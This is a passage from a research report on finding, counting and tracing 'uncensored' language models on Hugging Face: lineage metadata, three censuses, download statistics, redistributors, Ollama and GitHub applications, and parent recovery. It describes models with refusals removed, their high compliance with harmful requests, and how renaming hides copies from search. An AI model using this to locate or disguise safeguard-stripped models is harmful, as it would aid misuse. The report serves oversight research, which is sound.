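A further 2,501 declarations matched no model that Stalnaker could identify. The parents may have been on another site, their owners may have deleted, renamed or hidden them, or the uploader may have mistyped the name. Deletion can break many links at once. The second-largest redistributor in the 10a Labs census disappeared from Hugging Face, along with its 936 quantized copies, after the company had collected its data. Any derivative that named one of those copies as its parent now points to a missing model. An old snapshot of the hub's metadata may be the only way to identify that model.

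### Why the record has gaps

The field is optional and models run without it, so the record depends on uploaders choosing to fill it in for other people's benefit. In April and May 2026, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues surveyed 50 people who publish language models on Hugging Face and 95 who build such models into software (*When Model Release Meets Model Reuse*, 2026). Only 22% of the publishers said they fully document more than four fifths of their models. Time pressure always or often got in the way, said 64%, while 39% said the same of the technical difficulty of recording every detail, 28% of low demand and 28% of the lack of a clear standard.

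There is some support for the view of publishers who see little demand for lineage information. When choosing a model to build on, 49% of publishers rated disclosure of its base model as critical, but only 25% of users did. Just 6% of users put hidden upstream models among their three main worries, while 42% chose performance that falls short of the publisher's claims. Few users will appreciate the time an uploader spends reconstructing a model's ancestry. The 2022 finding that models with cards drew most of the downloads might suggest that documentation attracts users, but it could just as easily be because well-known developers have staff to write cards.

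Only 28% of publishers and 31% of users had traced a model's lineage beyond its immediate parent. The most common obstacle was information scattered over several sites for publishers (54%) and an undocumented base model for users (45%). Ajibode and colleagues attribute the low rate of tracing to poor documentation rather than a lack of interest. Both probably contribute, since few users rated the base model as critical.

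The survey is small and its respondents are unlikely to be typical. About 7% of the invited publishers and 5% of the invited users replied, and people who spend 20 minutes answering questions about documentation presumably care about it more than most. The survey's percentages support a rough ranking of the obstacles but little more.

Software causes other gaps. About 30% of the derivatives that Laufer and colleagues examined had cards containing the phrase "automatically generated" or its reverse. The phrase appeared in fine-tunes and adapters but not in merges or quantized copies, so it probably comes from the libraries people use for training. This automation can improve the lineage record, because a training program can enter the name of the model it loaded in a field the uploader might have left blank. But it can also enter a folder on the uploader's disk instead, as happened in the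 failed upload described earlier.

Conversion scripts can copy a producer's wrong entry into every quantized version, and a faulty script can add its own errors to many models. One redistributor in the 10a Labs census had more than 26,000 models of all kinds.

Merges make the problem worse because the number of entries that must be correct grows quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that each parent entry has an 80% chance of being correct and that errors are independent. A quantized copy of a fine-tune is two steps from the root, and the chance that both entries are correct is 64%. If somebody merges Midnight-8B with another two-parent merge, the new model has two parents and four grandparents. The chance that all six entries are correct is 26%, and they still don't reach the root. Real errors are not independent, but long chains of merges will have poor records even if most uploaders are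 careful. In the survey, 36% of publishers named overlapping adaptations as an obstacle to tracing.

Some uploaders also have a reason to conceal a parent model. Its licence may forbid what they have done, or they may not want competitors to know what they started from. In the survey, 13% of publishers (only about five people) said that competitive concerns always or often kept them from documenting a model fully, and 10% (about four people) said the same of proprietary base-model details. The researchers found participants through public email addresses on linked GitHub profiles, which gave them 5,981 possible publishers out of 90,351 contributors. Someone deliberately hiding where a model came from is unlikely to be on that list, let alone to reply. Concealment may well be rare compared with haste and indifference, but the survey can't show that.

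### Whether uncensored models have better or worse records

At first sight, uncensored models are much better documented than models in general. 10a Labs identified an origin for all but 6.3% of the 12,360 repositories in its census, while only 29.6% of all models declare a parent.

The two numbers measure different things. 10a Labs uses "origin" to mean the family of the original model, such as Llama or Qwen. If an uploader leaves `base_model` blank, the repository's name can still reveal the family, for example by including "Llama-3". A closer comparison is with the 2024 study, in which configuration files identified a base model for 98% of language models. The figure for uncensored models is slightly lower, but the methods and dates differ too much for the gap to be meaningful. 10a Labs does not report how many repositories in its census had a `base_model` entry, or how many named the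 right parent.

There is reason to expect good records from some producers. People looking for an uncensored version of a particular model search for that model's name, so a producer who wants downloads has an incentive to name the parent model. Redistributors likewise benefit from naming a well-known producer. 10a Labs attributed about 1,800 quantized copies to one producer's 192 original uncensored models, so the names or metadata of those copies must have preserved a fair amount of information about their origin.

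Metadata less often records how a model was altered. For 21% of the original uncensored models, it did not indicate what kind of technique the producer had used. Merges with fanciful names are also likely to have poor records, for the same reasons as other merges. A producer who fears that the hub will remove the model or the developer will complain has more reason than most to omit the parent.

10a Labs found the models in its census largely through their labels. It searched for keywords suggesting a model was uncensored and went through the repositories of 15 known prolific producers. This search would probably miss an uncensored model with a bland name, an empty card and an unknown uploader. As an estimate for all uncensored models, the 6.3% figure is likely too low by an unknown amount.

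A fair comparison would start with a random sample of language models known to be derivatives, whatever their labels. Researchers would test which of them still refuse harmful requests, then check how often uploaders list the true parent of the uncensored models and of the ordinary ones. They would need to compare quantized copies with other quantized copies, since these make up about two thirds of the repositories in the 10a Labs census, and a redistributor's script may fill in the parent more reliably than a hobbyist does by hand. Running thousands of models would take far more computing than reading their cards. But a search that relies on what uploaders wrote will tend to miss the uncensored models with the worst lineage records.

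## Finding and counting uncensored models on a hub

Nobody knows how many uncensored models Hugging Face hosts. Three large censuses since 2025 have produced totals of 8,608, 11,598 and 12,360, while journalists have reported figures a little above 6,000. Much of the difference comes from what each figure includes. A fair estimate for early 2026 is roughly 4,000 altered models spread over some 12,000 repositories, plus an unknown number that are unlabelled.

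### How to run a census

There is no standard method, but most of these steps appear in the published searches:

1. Define the target. A model whose refusals somebody removed on purpose clearly counts. It is less clear whether to include an original that never learned to refuse, or a role-play model that may refuse as often as its parent.
2. Search names, tags and model cards for words such as "uncensored", "unfiltered" and "abliterated", a makers' label for one way of removing refusals. Recording which word found which repository makes it easy to drop a word that brings in mostly irrelevant models.
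3. Go through everything that known producers and redistributors have uploaded.
4. Classify the candidates. A person or a language model reads each card and decides whether the repository holds an original uncensored model, a repackaged copy, a merge, a dataset or something irrelevant.
5. Remove duplicates. Several words often find the same repository, and comparing identifiers fixes that. Recognising the same model in two repositories is harder, because quantization changes the stored numbers and the files no longer match.
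6. Run a sample of the models on harmful requests to see whether they answer.

In the invented Heron family, the second step would find Heron-8B-Uncensored and its quantized copy by name. It would find the merge, Midnight-8B, only through the `base_model` field on its card, which includes the uncensored parent's name. If the hobbyist had left that field blank, the third step would find the merge only if the hobbyist's account were already on the list.

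A tracker can also start from popular original models and collect every model that declares one of them as its parent. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), a paper on a safety patch for fine-tuned models, describes such a search. It ranked original models of 1 to 2 billion weights by their number of declared derivatives in January 2026, collected the fine-tunes and adapters of the top models, and kept those whose cards mentioned fine-tuning or safety. This method can find models whose names don't suggest they are uncensored, but only if their uploaders filled in `base_model`.

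### Three censuses

Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, searched Hugging Face for 18 words and word stems, with a cutoff of 9 September 2025. Sokhansanj then used filtering rules to remove models of the wrong type, such as image generators and speech recognisers, but kept ambiguous cases. This left 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts, less than half a percent of the more than 2 million models on the hub. The filtering did not test whether models that matched a search term had actually stopped refusing requests.

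In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) built a graph that connects each model to its parents and training datasets, so that they could identify uncensored models even when the model cards contained little information. One card, for example, contained no information about whether the model refused requests, but it listed an uncensored parent and a dataset full of harmful content, which together made it fairly clear that the model was uncensored.

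Their software turns each card's description and any named relatives into a list of 4,096 numbers. A neural network then computes a new list for each model by combining the lists of its neighbours in the graph:

```text
h'(v) = sum over neighbours u of  a(v,u) × W × h(u)
```

Here h(u) is the list for neighbour u, W is a table of learned weights, and a(v,u) sets how much u counts when the network classifies model v. A final layer converts the result into a probability that v is uncensored. The network learned from 1,218 uncensored models, 1,218 ordinary ones and 171 datasets, all labelled by people.

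Lin and colleagues say they discovered 11,598 uncensored models among more than 700,000. The larger number is an estimate of the hub's size in June 2024. The network classified only 17,104 candidates, 15,732 of which came from a search for 15 words.

10a Labs searched the hub using 55 terms, including Chinese and Japanese ones, and covered repositories published between January 2024 and early March 2026. The search also included the hub's datasets and every upload by 15 prolific producers. GPT-5 sorted the 17,727 candidates in a single pass and rejected 5,367 of them. The remaining 12,360 were 3,471 original uncensored models, 8,164 repackaged copies, 547 merges and 178 datasets.

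| | Sokhansanj | Lin and colleagues | 10a Labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | To 9 September 2025 | To 1 July 2025 | January 2024 to early March 2026 |
| Main search | 18 words and stems | 15 words, 41 names of well-known models | 55 terms, 15 producers |
| Sorting | Rules on model type | Graph network | GPT-5, one pass |
| Total | 8,608 | 11,598 | 12,360, including 178 datasets |
| Models run as a check | 20 altered, 5 unaltered | 84 uncensored, 22 ordinary | None reported |

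### Why the totals differ

The dates each census covers matter a lot because production sped up. 10a Labs counted about 89 new originals a month until an automated uncensoring tool appeared in November 2025, and about 338 a month afterwards. Roughly 1,500 of its 3,471 originals therefore date from after the other two censuses ended. But 10a Labs left out everything published before 2024, which the other two included.

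The choice of search words can matter just as much. Sokhansanj's list includes "roleplay" and "role-play", but many role-play models have never had their refusals removed and could be counted anyway. Sokhansanj stored the results for each search word and published the study's data, so others could recount without those two. Lin and colleagues searched for "NSFW" and "lewd", which raises a similar problem, although their network could reject irrelevant results.

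Lin and colleagues also used a much broader definition, counting any language model without proper safeguards, including unaltered originals. Their first 36 uncensored models include GPT-J, an early open model with no refusals to remove. These 36 are dated 2 March 2022, but that is only the hub's placeholder date for older repositories.

All three totals count repositories. Leaving out repackaged copies and datasets reduces the 10a Labs total to 4,018 originals and merges. Lin and colleagues classified 8,647 of the models they counted as compressed versions of others, leaving 2,951. Even these smaller numbers include successive versions of the same model, so "12,000 uncensored models" overstates what 10a Labs found.

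Journalists have mostly used tag counts, which take minutes to produce. In May 2026, an NPR story carried by WYSU reported that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024. Stokel-Walker reported more than 6,500 in July, but that figure also includes models tagged as uncensored or with the name of a popular uncensoring tool, so the difference between the two counts doesn't measure growth.

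The tenfold rise since 2024 probably also overstates growth. "Abliterated" was a new label then, and NPR cited research showing that models with this label now outnumber those altered in other ways, so some of the increase must come from producers switching methods. Tag counts also miss copies whose uploaders didn't add the tag, and they fall when an account disappears, as the second-largest redistributor's did.

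### Precision and recall

Precision is the share of the models in a census that really are uncensored. Recall is the share of all the uncensored models on the hub that the census includes. With both, anyone can correct a reported total:

```text
true total = reported total × precision / recall
```

Suppose a census reports 12,000 models. These invented cases show how far the true total could be from that:

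| Precision | Recall | Wrongly included | Missed | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 600 | 600 | 12,000 |
| 90% | 60% | 1,200 | 7,200 | 18,000 |
| 70% | 90% | 3,600 | 933 | 9,333 |

10a Labs measured neither. It did disclose that GPT-5 rejected 30.3% of the candidates. That is the share of search results that were irrelevant, provided GPT-5 judged them correctly, and not an error rate for the final list. If GPT-5 wrongly rejected a tenth of the 5,367, the census missed 537 repositories that belonged in it. If it wrongly accepted a tenth of the 12,360, the total is 1,236 too high. Checking 200 accepted and 200 rejected repositories by hand would have shown whether errors on this scale were likely.

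Lin and colleagues report 98.85% precision and 98.86% recall for their network on the labelled models, against 82.60% and 74.18% for keyword matching. These appear to be averages over the uncensored and the ordinary models, because recall is almost equal to accuracy for every method they tried. The keywords could therefore have caught nearly every uncensored model while wrongly flagging about half of the ordinary ones, or caught only half of the uncensored models with hardly any false alarms. The first is more likely, since 866 of the 1,218 uncensored examples came from models already tagged as uncensored.

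That choice of examples also made the test fairly easy, because the ordinary examples came from companies and other official organisations whose cards described safety training. A hobbyist's model with an empty card is much harder to classify. The network missed one model with "uncensored" in its name because the repository had no description and no declared relatives. It also flagged an ordinary Llama model because its card included a warning about risky outputs.

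Lin and colleagues also ran 84 of the models they had identified and judged all of them to be uncensored. They had picked 48 at random, 12 for each of four production methods, and the rest were parents of those models. Compressed copies make up three quarters of all the models they identified, but the evidence for that group comes mainly from 12 models. Although all 12 were judged uncensored, as many as 22% of the compressed copies could still be misidentified, at the 95% confidence level.

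### What download counts measure

The download figures differ even more than the model counts. Sokhansanj found 43.1 million downloads across 8,608 repositories, 837 of which had no download figure. Lin and colleagues give a mean of 15,461 downloads per model, which implies about 179 million for their 11,598 models. That is about four times Sokhansanj's total, although Lin and colleagues' data ended two months earlier.

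The biggest reason is that the larger figure includes very popular models that nobody had uncensored. Lin and colleagues' ten most downloaded models account for 85 million of the 179 million downloads. Seven of the ten are original releases from the French company Mistral and the research group EleutherAI, and these seven account for 73 million. The paper's headline example of an uncensored model, with over 19 million downloads, is the top model, Mistral-7B-v0.1, but this is a base version without safeguards that nobody had tampered with.

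Without the top ten, the total is 94 million. Another 15 models had over a million downloads each, but no more than about 2.6 million, since they rank below the top ten. Removing those leaves 56 to 79 million, or roughly 4,800 to 6,800 per model. Sokhansanj's mean is about 5,500 for repositories with a download figure. The comparison is rough, because that mean includes Sokhansanj's most popular models, but most of the difference clearly comes from a few models at the top of Lin and colleagues' list.

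Download counts also measure file requests rather than people. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the hub counts every request for certain files in a model's repository, by default `config.json`, including requests that only ask for information about a file without fetching it. Somebody who starts a fresh cloud machine every morning can therefore add a download every day. All GGUF files count, so copying a whole repository with twelve levels of compression adds twelve downloads. For datasets, according to Hugging Face's *Datasets Download Stats*, the hub counts all of a user's requests within five minutes as one download, but the rules for models include no such grouping.

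Other errors make the download count too low. A reply in the forum thread *Why is the monthly download count for my uploaded models still showing* gives two reasons why a model in use may show zero downloads. The repository may lack the file the hub uses to count downloads, or people's software may fetch the weights without requesting that file. Hugging Face's figures also leave out copies that people share directly or get from another registry.

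Even the all-time download total can fall. In *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* (2026), a user reported that three popular models had lost between 3.6% and 10.4% of their all-time downloads in five days that June, with one losing 1.7 million. Someone later replied that this was a known issue the team was working on. Until the team fixes it, subtracting last month's total from this month's is an unreliable measure of growth.

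Download counts are most useful for comparing similar models in the same format on the same day, and comparisons across formats are riskier. Sokhansanj attributed only 10.1% of downloads to quantized copies and concluded that users mostly prefer the uncompressed models, but also attributed 21.5% of all downloads to the largest redistributor, an account that specialises in quantized copies. These figures seem inconsistent. In January 2026 the journal published a two-page notice on Sokhansanj's article under the title *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, which is worth checking before reusing these figures.

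### Whether the models really comply

A label is only the uploader's claim, so Sokhansanj also tested 20 altered models and 5 unaltered ones on 50 requests that a safe model should refuse. The altered models complied with 80.0% of them on average, and the unaltered ones with 19.2%. Partial answers counted as compliance, while nonsense and errors counted as refusals. All but three of the requests used none of the tricks people use to get around refusals.

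The gap is much too large to be due to chance, but the 80.0% figure comes from a narrow group of models. The selection favoured large, recent models within each family. The smallest had about 14 billion weights, although the most common size in the census was about 8 billion. Eighteen of the 20 had "abliterated" or "uncensored" in their names, and seven came from one redistributor. The result therefore supports the view that models advertised as uncensored usually are, but it does not show how often the role-play models in the census refuse.

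The comparison group is also small, with only five unaltered models. One of them, a DeepSeek model, complied with 39% of the requests, which raises the group's average. The other four averaged about 14%. Several of the altered models came from families with no unaltered member in the test.

The requests varied in seriousness. Some asked for drug recipes or phishing scripts, while others tested Chinese or European rules. One asked for a poem praising Tibetan independence or Taiwan's sovereignty, which may break the rules in China but poses little danger. A model's score therefore combines compliance with harmful requests and compliance with political ones.

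Lin and colleagues tested altered models alongside their parents on 55 harmful requests. Depending on the method of alteration, the parents answered 13% to 21% of the requests without refusing, and the altered models answered 68% to 78%. Compressed copies answered 68%, close to their parents' 72%, which supports counting a quantized copy of an uncensored model as uncensored. They detected refusals by searching for 227 stock phrases, so an unusually worded refusal would have been counted as an answer. Their separate ratings of how harmful the answers were showed the same pattern.

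Sokhansanj had GPT-5 grade the answers and checked its grades against the author's own labels for 300 of them. GPT-5 agreed with the author on compliance in 99.7% of cases. Llama 3.3 agreed in only 68.3%, so the choice of grader can change the result considerably. Sokhansanj devised the categories and was the only human labeller, so the check can't show whether other people would have agreed. The figure also differs between versions of *Uncensored AI in the Wild*. 10a Labs cites 74.1% from the preprint, while the published article gives 80.0%.

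Altered models still refused about a fifth of the requests, so a census based on running the models needs a cutoff for counting one as uncensored. Under a fixed cutoff, such as 50% compliance, a model that rose from 39% to 55% would count the same as one that started near zero and also passed. Comparing each model with its parent avoids this problem but requires knowing the parent.

### What keyword search misses

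Keyword search finds models whose names or cards label them as uncensored, but misses those with generic names and empty cards. It also misses labels in languages the search terms don't cover, and 10a Labs used only English, Chinese and Japanese terms.

Graph-based learning could find some of these models through related models. The published version could find few this way, because 92% of its candidates had already matched a search word. Running it on every language model with a declared parent would be a better test. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that it would still fail when metadata is false or missing.

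Random sampling would give an unbiased estimate but would require testing many models. If 2,000 of 2 million repositories contained unlabelled uncensored models, a random sample of 1,000 would include one on average. Sampling only derivatives of popular language models would make finding one more likely, although each sampled model would still have to be downloaded and run.

An easier check is to compare two different searches. Suppose a keyword search finds 8,000 uncensored models, and a search through declared parents finds 2,000, of which 1,600 are also on the keyword list. The keyword search caught 80% of the second group, which suggests a total of about 10,000. This estimate is probably too low because either search finds well-documented models more easily, and both will miss a model with an invented name and an empty card.

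## Following copies through repackaging, other registries and applications

About two thirds of the repositories in the 10a Labs census are repackaged copies, so finding Heron-8B-Uncensored is only the first step in tracking it. Copies may also be under other accounts on the same hub, on other hubs and registries, and in applications.

### Producers and redistributors

10a Labs identified at least 1,055 producers and at least 1,011 redistributors on Hugging Face. About 24% of the producers, or some 250 accounts, also repackaged models. Most producers (61%) had published only one uncensored model, while the 22 busiest made 31% of the original uncensored models.

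Repackaging is much more concentrated. Three accounts made 52% of the copies (2,905, 936 and 364). The third-largest describes itself as part of the largest account's team, so the three accounts may be two operations. That team made 40% of the copies. The largest account works semi-automatically and takes public requests, with about 3,000 discussions so far. A model can therefore get a quantized copy without its producer doing anything.

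It is less clear how far these accounts specialise in uncensored models. According to 10a Labs, such models make up 80% of the largest redistributor's output and 6% of the third-largest's. But the company's other figures for the third-largest account, 364 uncensored models out of more than 26,000, give only about 1.4%. If the 80% is similarly overstated, the largest redistributor may also convert mostly ordinary models.

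Redistributors have had far more originals to copy since November 2025, when the automated uncensoring tool appeared and the monthly number of new originals almost quadrupled. The number of accounts that had produced at least one original grew from roughly 640 to more than 1,055. Producers used the tool for 132 originals in its first month, over half of that month's total. About 49% of the tool's users stopped after one model, compared with 69% to 75% of producers who used further training.

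Redistributors seem to have kept up with the originals. Uncensored uploads of all kinds peaked at between 879 and 1,077 a month in early 2026. If about 338 of those were originals, which is the monthly average since the tool appeared, there were still roughly two other uploads, mostly copies, for each original.

### How many copies a model gets

The average original has 2.4 repackaged copies, but the number varies widely. The producer whose 192 originals led to about 1,800 copies averaged more than nine per original, while everyone else averaged 1.9. A single model that a commercial AI service had commissioned got 73 copies. 10a Labs doesn't report how many originals have no copies, and there could be many.

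The average may also be too high, because it counts copies of pre-2024 models but not the models themselves, or too low, because originals from the last weeks of the census had little time to attract copies. Data from Lin and colleagues give a similar ratio, 2.9 to one, although their count includes unaltered originals.

### What each crossing loses

Each time a model moves, some of the information that would help identify it may stay behind:

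| Crossing | What a tracker can usually still use | What may be lost |
|---|---|---|
| Producer to redistributor | Repository name, declared parent | Configuration file, login requirement |
| Hugging Face to another hub | Account and model names, a note of the source | Place in the model tree, later corrections |
| Hugging Face to the Ollama registry | The weights, and whatever name the uploader chose | Front matter, producer's account |
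| Registry to application | A model name in the code or README | Which copy or version the user receives |
| Application to hosted service | Settings pages, network traffic, users' discussions | The model's public name |

Models often lose their configuration file when they are repackaged as GGUF, because a GGUF file carries its own settings. Lin and colleagues found configuration files for only 5,294 of their 11,598 models, so in most cases a tracker couldn't have used `_name_or_path` to identify the parent. A repackaged copy may also be easier to get anonymously. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* notes that some developers make people log in before downloading a model, but other accounts that host it don't have to require a login.

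Lin and colleagues also searched five other hubs for the models they had identified on Hugging Face. They found 3,826 of them (33%), with model cards that named Hugging Face as the source. OpenCSG had 2,473 and ModelScope 1,670, while Kaggle, John Snow Labs and WiseModel had 162 between them. The search matched account and model names, so it would have missed renamed copies. Some of the 3,826 are presumably unaltered originals, because the researchers defined "uncensored" broadly.

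The ModelScope figure is somewhat surprising because *Uncensored AI in the Wild* describes other hubs as far less widely used than Hugging Face and says that the Chinese government regulates access to uncensored models on ModelScope. If so, the rules had not kept out all such copies by mid-2025.

Nobody has published a comparable count for the Ollama registry, which 10a Labs did not search. Its models are also harder to match to those on Hugging Face. *OllamaDrama* (2026), a study of attacks on exposed AI servers, describes commands for downloading a model from a registry, copying it locally and uploading it to a registry. Somebody could use these to publish Heron-8B-Uncensored as `night-owl`, and a search for "Heron" or "uncensored" would not find it.

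Copies of a model usually can't be tracked once they reach a private machine, but some owners leave their Ollama installations reachable from the internet, where researchers can find them. *Silent Brothers*, a study by SentinelLABS (the research team of the security company SentinelOne) and the internet-scanning company Censys, mapped such installations. Ollama has a command that lists the models on a machine, so an exposed installation can reveal their local names. Scans like this miss machines kept off the public internet, whose owners may well use different models.

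### Where applications get their models

On GitHub, 10a Labs found 1,643 applications that use, recommend or default to an uncensored model. Ollama appears in 43% of their READMEs, and direct downloads from Hugging Face in 14%. This suggests that Ollama is the more common route, but the name refers to both a registry and a program that can also run files from elsewhere. At least 43% of the READMEs mention neither route.

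The number of copies on Hugging Face is a poor guide to which models developers use. One family of uncensored models powers 499 of the applications (30%), and 10a Labs attributes this mainly to the family's default availability in the Ollama registry. Models from the producer with about 1,800 copies on Hugging Face power only 109 applications, but those are relatively popular, with 4,264 of the roughly 11,600 stars (GitHub's version of a "like") given to all the applications.

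10a Labs classed 411 of the applications, or 25%, as explicitly malicious. Lin and colleagues put 14 of 229 GitHub applications, or 6%, in that category. All 14 were for sexual role-play or storytelling, whereas 10a Labs' larger collection has 257 cybersecurity tools and nine malware generators.

Different definitions probably explain much of this gap. 10a Labs counted an application as malicious if it was for hacking, fraud or malware, or for content that specifically exploits the lack of refusals. It called all the others "ambiguous" and had no category for harmless ones. Two security professionals reviewed the smaller collection by hand and judged most of the applications to be benign programs for running a model locally. The 25% is a rough figure because 10a Labs did not validate its classification against human judgments. It is also a share of applications rather than users, and the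 average application has about seven stars.

Hosted services are harder to trace because the model runs on the company's servers. Lin and colleagues found 188 websites that seemed to offer uncensored text generation, but could identify the underlying models for only 65, of which 52 used at least one uncensored model. One role-play service with over 14,000 active users had relabelled two well-known uncensored models "LLMv1 (NSFW)" and "LLMv2 (NSFW)", and the researchers learned the models' real names from users' discussions.

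Large resellers seem to play little part in distributing uncensored models. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* found only one among the 529 models on OpenRouter, which sells access to models from many companies. Smaller outlets are more common. For example, 110 of the GitHub applications that 10a Labs found mention Telegram, where people can chat with a bot without installing anything or knowing which model it runs.

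According to 10a Labs, 77 GitHub repositories use either a commercial service's paid interface or the model that the service commissioned, but the count doesn't separate them. The difference matters for tracking because the company behind the service can monitor use of its interface but not of the model's 73 repackaged copies.

### What remains after a removal

Suppose a hub has 100 uncensored originals and 240 quantized copies, which is close to the real ratio. The largest redistributor made 86 of the copies and the second-largest made 26, in line with their real shares. The next figures are invented, because nobody has published the real ones. Ten originals have no copies, 36 were copied only by the largest redistributor, four only by the second-largest, and the other 50 by several accounts.

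| Account removed | Repositories lost | Models gone from the hub | Remaining models with no quantized copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Producer of six widely copied originals | 6 | 0 | 10 |
| Producer of two originals nobody copied | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Largest redistributor | 86 | 0 | 46 |
| Second-largest redistributor | 26 | 0 | 14 |

Removing the popular producer leaves all six models available in quantized form, but the full-precision originals disappear. This matters to anyone who wants to alter the models because, according to *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, further training and merging give much worse results on quantized copies. Removing the obscure producer takes two models off the hub completely.

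Removing the largest redistributor deletes far more repositories but doesn't eliminate any model from the hub. It leaves 36 more originals without a quantized copy, and anyone with conversion software can make new quantized copies. If the hub also removed the producers of those 36 originals, all 36 models would disappear from it. Copies on other hubs, in the Ollama registry and on people's disks would still exist in every case.

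The only real case for comparison is the disappearance of the second-largest redistributor, whose 936 copies were 11% of the total. 10a Labs doesn't say whether Hugging Face removed the account or its owner deleted it. It says the models persist as downstream copies but gives no count.

That is plausible. If other hubs mirrored this account's models at the 33% rate that Lin and colleagues found, about 310 of the 936 would still be available there. The largest redistributor had probably also converted many of the same originals. Anyone with the list of 936 names could check how many of the parent models still have a quantized copy on Hugging Face, and how many of those copies appeared after the account disappeared. That check would provide the best available evidence on what a removal achieves.

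### Whether redistributors are the narrowest point

10a Labs calls redistribution "the ecosystem's narrowest point" because action against a few redistributors would affect more of the supply than similar action against producers. Removing the three largest redistributors would delete 4,205 copies, compared with about ten originals for three average producers.

Downloads are also concentrated in a few accounts. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, the top 20 accounts hosted 54% of the repositories and drew 85.8% of the downloads, and the top five alone drew 60.6%. The abstract attributes the 60% to the top 5% of accounts (about 65 accounts), but the results section makes clear that it was the top five accounts.

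But removing a few large accounts probably wouldn't have a lasting effect, because the evidence suggests that others can easily replace them. An earlier redistributor made many of the popular quantized versions of both original and altered models. By 2025 it had become less active, according to *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, yet the supply of copies kept growing. The current largest redistributor had 1,593 repositories in that article's data from September 2025 and 2,905 in the 10a Labs census six months later, although the two studies used different search terms.

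The leading repackagers of open models in general change quickly too. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) analysed Hugging Face's own download records in *Economies of Open Intelligence*. One repackaging organisation had 16.4% of downloads of models created in the year to August 2025, but only 4.0% in the all-time ranking. Together with two other repackagers, it had more than 22% of downloads of those newer models. These figures include image and video models.

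Redistributors have good scripts, a reputation and the patience to process thousands of models, but they don't control anything scarce. 10a Labs also attributes the concentration to operational capacity. Suddenly removing a redistributor would still be more disruptive than the gradual decline of the earlier one. Other accounts would probably replace copies of popular models within days, but obscure models might never get another copy.

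The company's own GitHub data suggest that distribution may be more concentrated at the Ollama registry. If 30% of applications use one family of models largely because Ollama offers it by default, changing that default could affect more new applications than losing any one redistributor. Existing users would keep their files.

### Whether people download the quantized copies

How much redistributors matter depends partly on whether people use quantized copies, and the two main studies disagree about this. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* classifies 47.5% of uncensored repositories as quantized but attributes only 10.1% of downloads to them. 10a Labs argues that a model is not, in practice, available to application developers at scale unless someone has quantized and mirrored it.

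The 10.1% figure is almost certainly too low. The author's software classified repositories by searching their names, tags and configuration data for markers such as "4-bit" or "gptq", and labelled any repository without a marker as 32-bit, meaning unquantized. It recorded "gguf" separately, as a type of packaging. A GGUF repository often holds files at several levels of compression, so its name may not give a number of bits. The software would therefore have counted `redistributor/Heron-8B-Uncensored-GGUF` as full precision unless the repository's tags or configuration data contained a marker.

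The article's other figures suggest that this happened often. At least 53.5% of the repositories contained GGUF files, more than the 47.5% that supposedly had any kind of quantization. GGUF files can hold unquantized weights, but people mostly use the format for quantized ones.

The largest redistributor's downloads also suggest that the article undercounts downloads of quantized models. This account has 21.5% of all downloads, about 9.2 million. All seven of its models in the article's compliance test had names ending in "GGUF", and none of the names gave a number of bits. If all the account's models are quantized, then quantized models account for at least 21.5% of downloads, and the author must have misclassified more than half of the account's downloads or removed them as ambiguous. The article also gives 2.76 million as the total downloads for all GGUF repositories, less than a third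 of this one account's total, so at least one of these figures must be wrong or use a narrower definition.

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* warns that "32-bit" only means a repository had no quantization label, and that the results are indicative. But its discussion treats the remaining 89.9% of downloads as evidence of what users prefer, which is more than the data can support.

In another study, by Longpre and colleagues, trained annotators labeled 2,875 of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face. Quantized models accounted for 12.2% of downloads in 2025, up from 3.8% in 2024. This is close to the low figure of 10.1% but can't confirm it, because text-generation models made up only about a fifth of the downloads in the sample. If all the quantized models generated text, they would account for 60% of text-generation downloads. The real share is probably lower, since some image models are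 quantized too.

A corrected figure could also be too high, because Hugging Face counts each GGUF file separately, which inflates the downloads of quantized copies. Longpre and colleagues limited this inflation by counting one download per user per day, but the public totals can't be adjusted this way.

The evidence from 10a Labs is indirect. New GitHub applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 by late 2025. The increase began to accelerate in mid-2025, before the automated uncensoring tool raised the supply of originals, and the company links it to improvements in Ollama. That fits the view that ease of use matters more than the number of models. But open-weight models were also improving, and AI coding tools were making all kinds of applications easier to write, so the timing alone isn't enough to conclude that quantized copies caused the increase.

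The two studies also cover different routes. Downloading a quantized copy from the Ollama registry doesn't add to Hugging Face's download count. People who alter or merge models probably download full-precision weights, while people who run them at home probably choose mostly quantized copies. The data behind *Uncensored AI in the Wild* are public, so anyone could check every GGUF repository for quantized files and recalculate the Hugging Face share. The Ollama share would still be missing.

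## Recovering a model's parent when the record does not name it

A repository with an invented name and a blank `base_model` field may still contain enough evidence to identify its parent. A program can read the model card and configuration file in seconds. Comparing weights requires downloading at least part of the model, and testing outputs requires running it or using a service that does. Most methods identify a model's family more reliably than its direct parent.

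Suppose someone fine-tunes Heron-8B-Uncensored for role-play and uploads the result as Dusk-8B without naming its parent. Someone tracking uncensored models who learns only that Dusk-8B belongs to the Heron family still doesn't know whether it came from the uncensored model.

### Reading the model card

Some uploaders leave the field blank but name the parent in the card's ordinary text. Podstawski (2026), in *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark*, measured how often a simple search of that text finds the parent. The audit covered HuggingBench, a set of test problems built from a December 2024 crawl of Hugging Face. One of its tasks is to name the base model of a derivative when the cards are provided without their front matter. This task has 2,055 test cases, 94% of them fine-tunes.

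The card search collected every model identifier on a card and ranked them in order of appearance. The right parent was on the list in 54.3% of cases and first in 54.2%, so a card that names the parent nearly always names it first. The best graph method from the original benchmark, which needs training on the links between models, datasets and accounts, ranked the right parent first in only 44.2% of cases but often placed it near the top. The benchmark's main score gives full credit for first place, half for second, a third for third and so on. The two methods scored about the same, with 0.542 for the card search and 0.549 for the graph method.

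The card search and the graph method also fail on different models. When Podstawski listed the identifiers from the model card first and the graph method's suggestions after them, the score rose to 0.831. The totals imply that the graph method scored about 0.63 on the models where the card search had failed, which is higher than its overall average.

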